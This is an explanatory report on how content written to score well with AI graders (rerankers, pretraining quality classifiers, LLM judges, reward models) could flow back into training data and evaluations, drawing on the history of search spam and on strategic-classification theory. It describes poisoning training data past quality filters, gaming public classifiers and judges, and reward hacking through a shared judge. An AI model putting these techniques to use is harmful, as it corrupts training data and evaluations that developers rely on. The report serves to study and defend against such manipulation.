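# When AI graders become targets: how content written for model judges feeds back into training data and evaluations

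## What AI graders are and how their scores could feed back into training

An AI grader is a model whose score decides what people see, what a developer keeps for training, or what a system rewards. Search engines have scored web pages by formula since the 1990s. In the 2020s, language models, which are programs that learn to predict and produce text, took over much of that scoring. They also began to score the text used to train new models and the answers those models give. A good score can bring a seller customers or move a model up a leaderboard, so people have a reason to write text that scores well. That text goes on the web, where developers collect data to build the next models and graders. How much of this loop exists in practice is an empirical question.

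### What graders do

The most visible use of AI graders is choosing pages for an answer engine, a system that retrieves web pages and has a language model write one answer from them, usually with citations. If someone asks how often a person can take ibuprofen, the engine finds many candidate pages, but only some will fit into the model's context, the text available to it while it writes. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese search company Baidu chooses pages. A language-model ranker scores each page by how much it contributes to an answer, and further checks cover the source, the date and the factual claims. Government and company sites pass the source check automatically, but an individual's page passes only if the author's field matches the question and the author's profile looks reliable. The weakest of the three results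 decides whether the page stays, so a respectable source cannot make up for a claim that other evidence contradicts.

A model that reorders retrieved pages by relevance or quality is a reranker. Liu and Hua (2026), in *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker*, set out a common way of getting a number from one. The system puts the question and a single page into a prompt, asks for a yes-or-no judgment of relevance, and takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

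score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the page scores 0.75. The page's text is part of the prompt, so whoever writes the page controls part of the input that produces its score.

AI graders are also used to choose the text that new models learn from. A quality classifier is a small model that scores crawled web pages, and its scores determine which pages enter a pretraining corpus, the text from which a language model first learns. One widely used classifier was built for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. Its makers had Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, rate extracts from web pages using a prompt reprinted in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026). An extract earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even with advertising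 mixed in. It earns a third point if it suits school use and reads coherently, and a fifth if it is outstanding for teaching children. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over the whole web would cost too much, so the makers trained a 110-million-parameter model to imitate the ratings and used it to score the pages.

The remaining use is scoring what models write. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human assessor, following instructions in a prompt. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a team asks a second model whether the first model's output is good. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judging (one text, one score), pairwise judging (which of two is better) and listwise judging (a whole set in order). A reward model also scores text, but it learns its criteria from examples instead of taking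 them from a prompt. Developers train it on preference data, typically pairs of answers with the better one marked, until it gives the preferred answer the higher score. It usually gives no explanation for its scores.

In SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, an LLM judge receives the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and returns a letter, with A for correct. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, with the same template, both to compute the test score and to assign rewards during training, 1 for an A and 0 for anything else. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) instead reports using smaller judges for training and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, only for the final test. The separation matters because a habit that fools a shared judge raises both the reward and the test score, so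 comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard or expensive to measure directly. FineWeb-Edu uses a chain of three proxies, each of which can introduce error. The goal is text that produces better models. Educational value stands in for that goal, Llama's rating stands in for educational value, and the small classifier's output stands in for Llama's rating.

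Some of that error is random and some is systematic. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow the distinction between reliability and validity from social science. A reliable measure gives consistent results, while a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that gives the same wrong score every time is reliable but not valid. Researchers mostly defend the use of LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human scores are often based on vague or inconsistent instructions, which makes agreement with them weaker evidence than it seems.

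In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen with AI graders because developers check a grader on text that people wrote before the grader existed. In that text, clear headings and tidy prose may well go along with careful content, because a writer who bothers with one often bothers with the other. Once writers are rewarded for high scores, they can supply the headings without the careful content, and the correlation weakens although the grader has not changed. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* makes the same point about evaluation. A judge that agreed with humans about older search systems may not agree with them about newer systems that have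 a similar judge built in. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, and then finding that BM25 is perfect. Goodhart's law describes a tendency and doesn't predict how quickly a measure will get worse. Writing for a score can even improve a text if what earns the score is something readers also want, such as real evidence.

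### The loop

Put together, the worry is a loop with five links.

1. *A grader scores text.* The score has to depend on something that a writer can change.
2. *Producers learn what scores well.* Producers include publishers, sellers, spammers and other models. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of shaping web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend it. Producers can learn by trial and error, from consultants, or from the engines' owners: Google (2026) released a guide for website owners in May, and its Search Console service reports how a site's pages perform in AI features.
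3. *They publish more of it.* Knowing a trick and using it widely are different things, and publishing costs money, though less than it did.
4. *Crawlers collect it.* A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically.
5. *Developers train or test later models and graders on it.* The text has to survive filtering, and in sufficient quantity to matter.

Search engines long ago encountered the early part of this sequence in link spam, links that people created only to raise a site's ranking, but the later part is newer. A shorter loop can also form without a marketer. A reward model scores a language model's answers, training shifts the language model toward whatever scored well, and users paste the results onto the web.

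Each of the five links is a separate factual question, so evidence for one is not evidence for the whole chain. A laboratory finding that some phrasing pleases a reranker doesn't show that any website uses it, and a count of machine-written pages doesn't show why their owners made them or whether any reached a training set. Producers can also be wrong about what works. Google says several popular GEO tactics, including special files for AI crawlers and cutting articles into small chunks, are unnecessary for its search. Google has an obvious interest in discouraging such efforts, so that advice needs independent testing. Even if each link had a four-in-five chance of holding, and the chances were independent, the complete chain would have only about a one-in-three chance. This calculation is a simplification, since real links hold by degrees.

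### Four things that are easy to confuse

Discussions of this subject conflate machine-written content, optimized content, poisoning and model collapse. If a hotel owner has a chatbot translate the breakfast page into German, with no thought of rankings, the result is machine-written content, meaning text that a language model produced or edited. If a marketer then rewrites the room descriptions by hand so that answer engines will recommend the hotel, those descriptions are optimized content, even if every word is true and written by a person. Google's rules make a similar distinction. They allow AI tools in writing that meets Google's ordinary standards, but mass-producing pages "primarily to manipulate rankings or generative AI responses" violates its spam policy. Even an accurate detector of machine-written text therefore does not measure optimization.

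A rival who plants pages about bedbugs so that future models will repeat the story is poisoning the training data. Poisoning is contamination placed on purpose to change what a model says or does. Contamination covers any unwanted material in a training set or a test, including material that arrived by accident. Poisoning can be combined with optimization. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to verify fully, so an attacker who knows how to raise a classifier's score could get planted text past the filter.

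In model collapse, models lose rare content and decline in quality, which can happen when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. The term describes an effect on models, not a type of page, and the effect requires neither bad intent nor a grader.

### How a web page becomes training data

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web snapshots. Their pipelines differ in filters and settings, but according to *FLUX* (2026) the core design is largely the same, so one well-documented pipeline can represent many. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every step of its web data processing.

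| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawl: 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024, with text extracted from the page code | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality score | 3.15 billion |

The rules are crude and take little compute. They drop pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are extremely long or short, are full of symbols or repetition, contain common spam phrases, or are not in English. For its separate collection of academic PDFs, the Olmo team also removed documents in which spam or search-optimization keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words. Deduplication then keeps only the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies. A marketer therefore gains little at this stage by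 posting the same article on a hundred sites, but a hundred differently worded versions could all survive, and a language model can write those in minutes.

Rules cannot detect text that is well formed but empty, which is why *FLUX* describes model-based classification as typically necessary on top of them. The Olmo 3 team trained its quality classifier with ordinary web pages as negative examples. The positive examples came from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and from OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, three collections that consist largely of chatbot output. The classifier's standard of quality thus comes partly from earlier language models. The team sorted all pages into 480 groups by topic (24) and quality tier (20), then sampled more heavily from the higher tiers, repeating some documents. A high score can therefore get a page repeated in the training data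 as well as included. Tracing experiments could measure how often optimized pages get through such filters.

### Influence at answer time and influence through training

A web page can influence a model's answer through training or retrieval. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and each page in the corpus has a small, diffuse effect on them. In retrieval, the engine looks up pages when a user asks a question and copies material from them into the context, so the model can use it without any change to the weights. Google's AI answers draw on its ordinary search index in this way. The model may send out several related queries at once, so a question about a weedy lawn can also bring up pages on herbicides.

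Retrieval and training affect answers on different timescales. The hotel's new room descriptions can appear in answers once the search index has them, and they soon stop appearing if the owner deletes the page. Olmo 3's web data, by contrast, contains nothing from after 2024, and whatever the model learned from older pages stays until someone trains it further or replaces it. To measure the effect of retrieval, a researcher can edit a page and ask the question again. Measuring the effect of training requires switching retrieval off and comparing models that learned from the page with models that didn't.

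OpenAI documents a separate crawler for each of the two routes. GPTBot gathers pages that may go into training, and OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results. A site owner can admit one and refuse the other in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. If a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so text written for the search results can become a candidate for training with no further effort, though it must still pass the filters before it enters a corpus. Retrieval can also feed back into a grader directly. Zhong and colleagues describe a stage at Baidu in which a model judges finished answers and traces its verdicts back to the source pages, as feedback for improving how the system picks pages. A retrieved page could therefore affect later versions of the selection system even if the model that writes the answers never trains on it.

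### Kinds of evidence

The history of search ranking shows what people did for money when high scores were valuable, although it involved an older kind of grader. Mathematical models show what would follow from stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold on the web. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one feature of a text, keep the rest fixed and see whether the score changes. This can show whether the feature affects the score for the graders and texts tested. Simulations also include competition and change over time. In *CHASE* (2026), for example, one model ranks documents, another rewrites them in response to the ranking, and a third assesses their quality. The researchers state that the simulation does not model the full behavior of deployed search systems, and the third model's assessments are themselves a proxy for quality.

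Researchers who survey the live web can count pages and date a change, but they can seldom tell from the text why someone wrote it. Tracing experiments send known documents through real filters to see which ones pass. Training experiments compare models trained with and without a given kind of text. They are the most direct way to show an effect on weights, but they are expensive, so they usually use models much smaller than the commercial ones. Studies of evaluations look for test material in training data, or for scores that rise when human judgments of the same outputs do not. Catching old spam is an easy test for a filter, so the informative trials of defenses are those in which the attacker knows about the filter and can rewrite the text.

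## The historical record: search ranking and link spam

Web search offers the longest record of what happens when money depends on a score. Search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages mainly by their words, so a page rose in the results for a term if it used that term often or in a prominent place, such as a heading. *Link Analysis*, a chapter of the 2011 textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, illustrates the weakness with an online shirt seller who wants visitors, whatever they were searching for. He adds "movie" to his page several thousand times, in the background color so that nobody sees it. If that fails, he searches for "movie", copies the top-ranked page and hides the copy in his own. He doesn't need to know the ranking formula, because he can see which pages rank well.

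Keyword stuffing is a form of web spam, the general term for pages built to mislead search engines. *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2010) divides web spam into self-promotion, which puts false signals on the page itself, and mutual promotion, in which many pages link to one another to raise their scores. Either can involve concealment, such as invisible text or cloaking, in which a site sends the crawler one page and human visitors another. The line between spam and ordinary promotion has never been clear. Search engine optimization (SEO), the work of improving a page's rank, includes many changes that also help readers, and a group of sites that link to each other may be a spam network or may just belong to friends.

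*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper by Brin and Page that introduced Google, reported that numerous companies already specialized in manipulating search engines. Search engines could make little use of metadata, the descriptive text in a page's code that visitors do not see, because site owners abused it to raise their rank. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own search page in the top ten results for its own name.

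### Detecting spam from its words

One fix was to look for pages whose wording was statistically unusual. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork proposed that machine-generated pages differ measurably from the rest of the web, and found that pages with extreme values were very likely to be spam. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues then measured how well this approach worked in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006). They inspected by hand a random sample of 17,168 English pages from the 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004, and labeled 13.8% as spam. This probably underestimates the share of spam on the web at the time, since the crawler already discarded some of it.

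For each page they computed simple quantities such as the number of words in the title, the average word length, how well the file compressed (repetitive text compresses well), and how probable its three-word sequences were given the rest of the collection. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely to be spam than not. Among pages that compressed to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Compression was the best single measure, but it found only 27.9% of the spam. A set of decision trees (flowcharts of tests on these quantities) found 86.2% and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages.

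The test pages came from the same 2004 sample as the training pages, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would have worked once spammers knew about it. Ntoulas and colleagues noted that a spammer could defeat a count of common words by repeating one of them, and they added another measure to catch this. A bigger weakness is that the classifier relied on the statistical traces left by cheap text. In 2004 a spammer who needed thousands of pages had to repeat text or string words together at random, and both leave such traces. A language model can now write fluent, varied pages for very little money, so this type of filter loses much of the evidence it relied on.

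### PageRank and the link farm

Google's answer to keyword stuffing was to give weight to signals outside a page owner's control. It credited the words in a link to the page that the link pointed to, so other people's descriptions of the shirt page counted as well as the seller's own. And it ranked pages partly by PageRank, a measure of importance computed from links alone. In the notation that later work settled on, the PageRank of a page p is

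PR(p) = (1 − b)/N + b · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The damping factor b is usually 0.85. Brin and Page explain the formula through an imaginary surfer who clicks links at random and now and then gets bored and starts again on a random page. With probability b the surfer follows a link, and with probability 1 − b the surfer jumps. PR(p) is the share of time spent on p in the long run. (Their own version has 1 − b where this one has (1 − b)/N, which multiplies every score by N and leaves the order unchanged.) To compute it, the engine gives all pages equal scores and applies the formula over and over until the scores settle, which takes 50 to 75 rounds for the whole web according to *Link Analysis*.

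A plain count of incoming links would have been useless, since the shirt seller could make a million pages that all link to his shop. Under PageRank those pages pass on little, because nobody links to them. But even a page with no incoming links receives the jump share (1 − b)/N. A link farm is a set of pages built to raise the PageRank of one target by collecting these shares.

Suppose a spammer owns a target page and M farm pages. Each farm page links only to the target, and the target links to every farm page. Call the target's PageRank y, and call x the PageRank that reaches it from outside, for example through links the spammer has left in blog comments. The target passes on b·y, divided equally among the farm pages, and each of them also gets its jump share, so the PageRank of one farm page is

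f = b·y/M + (1 − b)/N

Each farm page sends b·f back to the target, and there are M of them. Leaving out the target's own jump share, which is tiny,

y = x + M·b·f = x + b²·y + b(1 − b)·M/N

Moving b²·y to the left side and dividing by 1 − b², which equals (1 − b)(1 + b), gives

y = x/(1 − b²) + (b/(1 + b)) · M/N

With b = 0.85 this comes to about 3.6·x + 0.46·M/N. The farm multiplies the PageRank the target gets from outside links by 3.6 and adds a term that grows with the number of farm pages. Since the average page has a PageRank of 1/N, a thousand farm pages lift the target to about 460 times the average even if the outside links contribute almost nothing. Without the target's links back to the farm pages, PageRank would leak out of the farm instead of circulating, and the same thousand pages would lift the target to only about 128 times the average.

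So manipulating PageRank cost roughly as much as making pages, and that cost fell. A multiple of 460 is less impressive than it sounds, because the highest-ranked pages score many orders of magnitude above the average. But hand checks of real sites soon showed that skilled spammers had reached high scores.

### Trust, nofollow and Penguin

Search engines could look for the shape of a link farm, one page linked both ways with thousands of others, and delete it, but spammers then built farms in other shapes. *Link Analysis* says this contest has no natural end and turns to methods that do not require finding the farms. The best known is TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, based on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A person checks a small seed set of sites by hand. The computation then runs like PageRank,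 except that when the bored surfer jumps, it is always to one of the approved seeds instead of a random page. Brin and Page had anticipated the idea in 1998, remarking that limiting the jumps to a chosen group of pages could make it nearly impossible to mislead the system.

Link farm pages are not seeds, so they lose their jump share (1 − b)/N, and the whole term in M/N disappears. This leaves y = x/(1 − b²), where x is now only the trust that arrives from outside the farm. A farm of a million pages is therefore worth no more than a farm of ten. The spammer still gets the multiplier of 3.6, but needs links from pages that the seeds lead to.

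Gyöngyi and colleagues tried this on all 31 million sites in the August 2003 index of AltaVista, then a major search engine. To choose seeds, they looked for sites from which many others could be reached by following links. Many sites at the top of that list were spam, because some spammers had copied an entire web directory onto their own sites to attract links. After discarding sites that no major directory listed, the researchers examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178, each controlled by an identifiable institution or company. For the test, they sorted sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score, and judged 50 sites from each. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest group were spam, even though the top two groups together held only 751 sites. In the ninth and tenth groups, 50% were spam. When they regrouped the same sites by TrustRank, the top five groups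 contained virtually no spam. *Topical TrustRank*, a later variation that accounts for subject matter, reduced spam among top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with the original.

One of the paper's three authors did all the judging, after watching professional spam reviewers work, and the spammers in the sample had no reason to plan for TrustRank. The method also puts honest new sites at a disadvantage, because it gives a score of zero to the more than 13 million sites that had no incoming links. A related measure, spam mass, is (r − t)/r for a page with PageRank r and TrustRank t. A page with ten units of PageRank and one of trust has a spam mass of 0.9, so nine-tenths of its PageRank comes from places that no trusted site leads to.

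That left x, the links from real sites. Blogs and newspapers let anyone post comments containing links. In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to honor nofollow, a tag that tells search engines not to pass credit through a link, and blog software began adding it to comments automatically. In the derivation, a tagged comment contributes nothing to x. Nobody published a convincing measurement of how nofollow affected the volume of spam, and posting a comment cost a spammer almost nothing with or without the tag. The tag also removed credit from good links. When Wikipedia applied it to all its outside links in 2007, links that volunteer editors had chosen with care stopped counting along with the spam. In 2019 Google announced that it would treat nofollow as a hint rather than a rule.

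Spammers also bought links. In April 2012 Google released its Penguin update, which lowered the rank of sites that its systems identified as stuffing keywords or taking part in link schemes. Google said that Penguin affected about 3.1% of English queries enough that an ordinary user might notice. A demoted site kept its lower rank until Google next ran the update, and the final wait was almost two years. The penalty also gave businesses a new way to attack a competitor, by buying bad links to its site. Google said this seldom worked, but in October 2012 it gave site owners a tool for disowning links to their sites.

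In September 2016, Google made its Penguin algorithm run continuously and changed it to discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site that benefited from them. When bad links are ignored, competitors can't hurt a site by pointing them at it, and owners aren't penalized for hiring a careless marketing firm. Ignoring them also weakens deterrence, because someone who buys links that don't work loses only the purchase price. Designers of any grader that can detect manipulation must likewise choose between ignoring it and penalizing it, and the better option depends on how often the grader would penalize the wrong party.

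### Content farms and machine-made pages

Content farms such as Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, chose topics from what people typed into search engines and paid freelancers small fees to write an article on each. The articles were on topic and grammatical, but many were of little use. None of the methods described so far would reliably catch them, since the text was ordinary prose with no hidden words and the sites often had real links.

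Google responded in February 2011 with the update later called Panda. Its engineers said that outside raters first answered questions about sample sites, such as whether they would be comfortable giving the site their credit card details. The engineers then built a classifier that reproduced the raters' division between good and bad sites. FineWeb-Edu later used the same method, with a language model in place of the raters. Panda scored whole sites, so a large number of thin articles could lower the ranking of good articles on the same site. This made bulk production risky for publishers with good rankings to lose.

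Google said that Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of its queries in the United States. Like the figure for Penguin, this measures how much Google changed its results, not whether they improved. A browser extension that let users block sites from their own results provided more informative evidence. Google had not used the extension's data to build Panda, yet the update addressed 84% of the several dozen domains that users blocked most. Google calculated that percentage itself, but people outside the company had chosen the domains.

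Machines were already writing spam before language models, but they did it badly. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes a large number of pages from a handful of servers in Germany, which assembled them on demand from a big stock of grammatical German sentences. The sentences would have passed a grammar test, but the stock was finite, so the same phrases turned up on page after page. A language model is not limited to a fixed stock of sentences. In January 2024, a search executive said in *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) that spam made with AI and "SEO parasites" had brought Google's results to the lowest point of the executive's 14-year career. Parasite SEO means placing promotional pages on a reputable site, such as a newspaper's, to benefit from its reputation. One executive's impression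 is weak evidence about the web as a whole, but the two methods complement each other, because AI makes pages easy to produce and a reputable host gives them a standing that text alone could not.

### Spam in a research collection

Spam also got into the tests researchers used to compare search systems. Each year at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), research groups run their systems on the same pages and queries, and human assessors judge the results. TREC's earlier web collections were largely free of spam; one consisted of government pages. In 2009 the organizers switched to ClueWeb09, a crawl of about a billion pages from the general web. Participants could search all 500 million of its English pages or a subset of about 50 million.

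Systems that searched the full English set did worse than those that searched the subset, although larger collections normally give better results at the top of the list because they contain more good pages. On average, 25% of the top ten results from the full set were relevant, against 38% from the subset. Cormack and colleagues, whose groups had taken part, examined the pages that their own systems had ranked in the top ten. For one group's trial queries on the full set, 81% of the sampled pages were spam, compared with 63% for the other group's system. Their definition of spam included junk pages regardless of the author's intent, so these percentages are not comparable with the 13.8% reported by Ntoulas and colleagues.

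They then built a simple filter that breaks each page into overlapping runs of four characters and adds up a learned weight for each run that occurs. It doesn't analyze links or words. An ordinary desktop computer scored all 500 million pages in 48 hours. They trained the filter on three sets of examples. The first was a collection of British websites from 2006 that other researchers had labeled, and the second was 756 pages that they had labeled themselves in under two and a half hours. The third needed no human labels for spam. They ran the 1,000 most popular search queries of 2008 through a simple search system and labeled every top-ten result as spam, on the assumption that spammers target popular searches. Given one spam page and one legitimate page from the full set, the combined filter would give the spam page the higher score about 95% of the time.

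Filtering out the spammiest 70% of pages improved nearly all of the 37 submissions on the full set and changed their order substantially. A basic keyword-matching system from the researchers' own university had come last, with an estimated 8% of its top ten results relevant. After filtering, it reached 44%, above the best unfiltered score of 41%. The submission in second place fell to fourteenth, and another rose from 33rd to second. Across all the submissions, scores before and after filtering were not significantly correlated (0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the smaller subset, which contained less spam, the correlation was 0.60. One of the few submissions that did not improve had returned only Wikipedia pages.

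The original ranking had therefore mostly measured how well each system happened to avoid spam. Avoiding spam is valuable in a search engine, but most of the participants thought they were comparing something else. The assessors' judgments were sound, but the spam in the document collection misled researchers about which retrieval methods worked. The spammers were targeting commercial search engines and had presumably never heard of TREC, so the damage to the evaluation was a side effect.

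### How long the repairs last

For most of this history, only a search engine's own staff could measure its success against spam. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) provide one of the few long independent measurements in *Is Google Getting Worse?*. From August 2022 to September 2023, they repeatedly collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks a fixed collection of popular pages with BM25.

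The researchers' main indicator was affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader follows them to a shop. These links are legitimate and fund some excellent review sites, but they fund a lot of mass-produced imitation too, so the researchers also classified the most frequent sites by hand.

| Source of results | Pages with affiliate links | Review farms among the most frequent sites | Spam among the most frequent sites |
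|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 16% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 15% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 15% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 10% | 3% |

ChatNoir's advantage in the last row comes partly from answering the question less well, because it returned fewer reviews of any sort (39% of its results, against 54% for Startpage). It probably also benefits from obscurity, since nobody optimizes pages for it. The row therefore doesn't show that a crude ranker is better than Google.

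The changes over time are more direct evidence of whether search engines can repair their rankings. Google released eleven substantial ranking updates during the year. Spam sites often vanished from its results within two weeks of an update, and two updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect, removing several spam sites entirely. Between updates, pages with many affiliate links gradually returned. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the updates work but that the benefit is mostly short-lived. They also found some lasting progress. Google ended the year with less affiliate spam than it began with, and between February and August 2023 Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy results by almost 70%. Over the same year the vocabulary of the results became more repetitive on all the engines, which the researchers take as a sign of falling quality. They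 suspect AI-written text is the cause but did not test for it.

Some of the spam sites had begun as real ones. Domains that appeared to have been sold or hijacked kept their old standing while serving generated product lists. Other sites published seemingly legitimate reviews for a while, then switched abruptly to mass spam. A search engine that rechecks its results can eventually catch the switch, but a single check made before the switch would approve the site.

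Google replied, fairly, that the study covered only product reviews, a narrow part of search, and that the study itself found Google had improved and was doing better than its rivals. In April 2024 the company claimed that changes it began making that March had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. It did not publish the sample, the definition of low quality or the method, so outsiders can't compare this figure with the independent one. The whole record has this problem, because the engines are private and most figures for success come from their owners. Even the academic work relies on these companies. Ntoulas and colleagues used Microsoft's crawl and had Microsoft co-authors, and the TrustRank paper had a co-author at Yahoo. Outsiders see the spam that got through but can rarely count what an engine stopped.

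### What made defense possible, and whether AI graders have it

Search engines did not defeat spam, but they remained useful to billions of people despite it, and several features of their position helped.

Search engines kept their ranking formulas secret and changed them. Brin and Page quote the chief scientist of Lycos, an early search engine, as saying that the services "closely guard the details" of their databases. Site owners could still learn by trial and error, but slowly, because they had to publish a page, wait for the crawler and guess which change had mattered, and the next update could undo what they had learned. Commercial answer engines are in much the same position today, but many other AI graders can be tested privately. Anyone can download the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and the prompt for SimpleQA's judge is public, so a writer can score a thousand drafts and publish only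 the one that scores highest.

Builders of training sets have an advantage that search engines lacked, because an archived crawl does not change. Cormack and colleagues filtered web pages from early 2009 with a classifier that the spammers could not have seen. A developer can likewise apply a new classifier to any archive, and writers can respond only in the next crawl.

The signals that lasted longest were hard to fake. Anyone can change their own page, but getting a link from a respected university requires persuading, paying or deceiving somebody else. An answer engine gets some of this protection if it draws on an ordinary search index, as Google's does, or checks the source, as Baidu's does. A quality classifier that reads only the text of a page has no such protection, because the writer controls all of its input. Neither does a reward model or an LLM judge that is given only the answer.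 Even signals that are hard to fake lose value once there is a market in them. Bought links, hijacked domains and parasite SEO all exploit a reputation that somebody else built.

In search, people checked the results. Gyöngyi and colleagues report that search companies employed specialists to scan the web for spam, which was slow and expensive but indispensable. Panda began with human raters, and ordinary users complain when results are bad. AI graders exist largely to avoid this expense, and anyone filtering 250 billion documents will read only a tiny fraction of them. A pretraining filter also has no users to complain when it keeps a bad page. Still, the TrustRank experiment needed hand checks of only 1,250 sites to choose seeds for 31 million, and Cormack's group labeled its 756 pages in an afternoon. A small amount of well-placed human judgment was effective in search, and it could be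 for AI graders too.

Finally, a single search company crawled and ranked the pages, bore the cost of the spam and could act against it. Fetterly and colleagues noted in 2004 that spam swells an engine's index and raises the cost of every query, which gives its owner a strong reason to remove it. The company behind an answer engine has a similar motive. Training and testing models involves more organizations. A non-profit may run the crawl, one laboratory may publish the filter and another may train on the output, while academics maintain a benchmark that uses a company's model as the judge. Each can hope that someone else will deal with the contamination, although a developer who pays for a training run has good reason to care what goes into it.

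Having a single owner also creates problems, because a company that can demote any site has power over other people's livelihoods. Some publishers lost income when Google began acting against parasite SEO, and the European Commission opened an investigation into the policy in November 2025. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google called the investigation misguided and pointed to a German court that had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid.

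## Theory: what happens when a score is a target and its winners become training data

The evidence from search engines covers one kind of grader, and most of it predates the training of large language models on web text. Theorists have tried to work out what happens more generally, mostly by studying one half of the loop at a time. Some model writers who change their text to suit a grader, but don't include training on the result. Others study a generative model that trains on its own best-scoring output, with no writers who plan around the grader.

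### Writers who respond to a grader

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the first half of this problem, a score becoming a target, as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects items. Contestant knows the classifier and can alter an item before submitting it, at a cost that depends on the change. Contestant wants acceptance at the lowest cost, while Jury wants to accept only the items that deserved it before they were altered. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other replies. Its equilibrium concept is the "strategic maximum", the best result Jury can get if Contestant always makes the best reply.

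Suppose an answer engine scores pages from 0 to 100, and pages that would naturally score 60 or more deserve a citation. A citation is worth $15 to a page's owner, and each extra point costs $1 of rewriting. If the engine sets its bar at 60, every page that started at 45 or more will clear it. If it raises the bar to 75, only pages that started at 60 or more can reach it for $15 or less, so the engine cites the right pages. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that the best classifier is always a threshold if costs are "separable", which roughly means that they depend on movement along a single scale. The same paper calls that assumption unrealistic, because it implies that for any two items, one can be turned into the other for free. Without such simplifications, finding the best classifier is computationally intractable,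 according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026).

With the higher bar, the owner of an honest 65-point page must spend $10 on points that readers don't need. The bar also stops working if rewriting gets cheap. At 10 cents a point, a citation worth $15 covers the cost of 150 points, more than the whole scale, so no bar can separate good pages from bad ones.

Jury sets its rule once, but developers retrain their graders. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the data they are about. D(θ) denotes the data that appear after a developer deploys a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of θ is the model's average error on D(θ). The model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) gives θ again.

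Suppose a developer sets the bar at the average score in the latest crawl, and writers respond so that the next average is 30 plus half the bar. A bar of 40 leads to an average of 50, then 55, then 57.5, approaching 60, where the bar and the average are equal. If each extra point on the bar raised the next average by more than one point, both could rise forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. If the error function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data respond weakly enough to the model, repeated retraining converges to a stable point. If any of these conditions fails, it may never converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that also retraining on data from earlier rounds reaches stability in a broader class of problems. This is mildly encouraging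 for pretraining sets, which tend to pool many years of crawls.

A grader can be stable, meaning that it stops changing from one retraining to the next, without measuring anything useful. Retraining only fits the grader to the web that its predecessor produced, and the grader can match that web while both are far from what people want. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points converge to the parameters with the *highest* performative risk.

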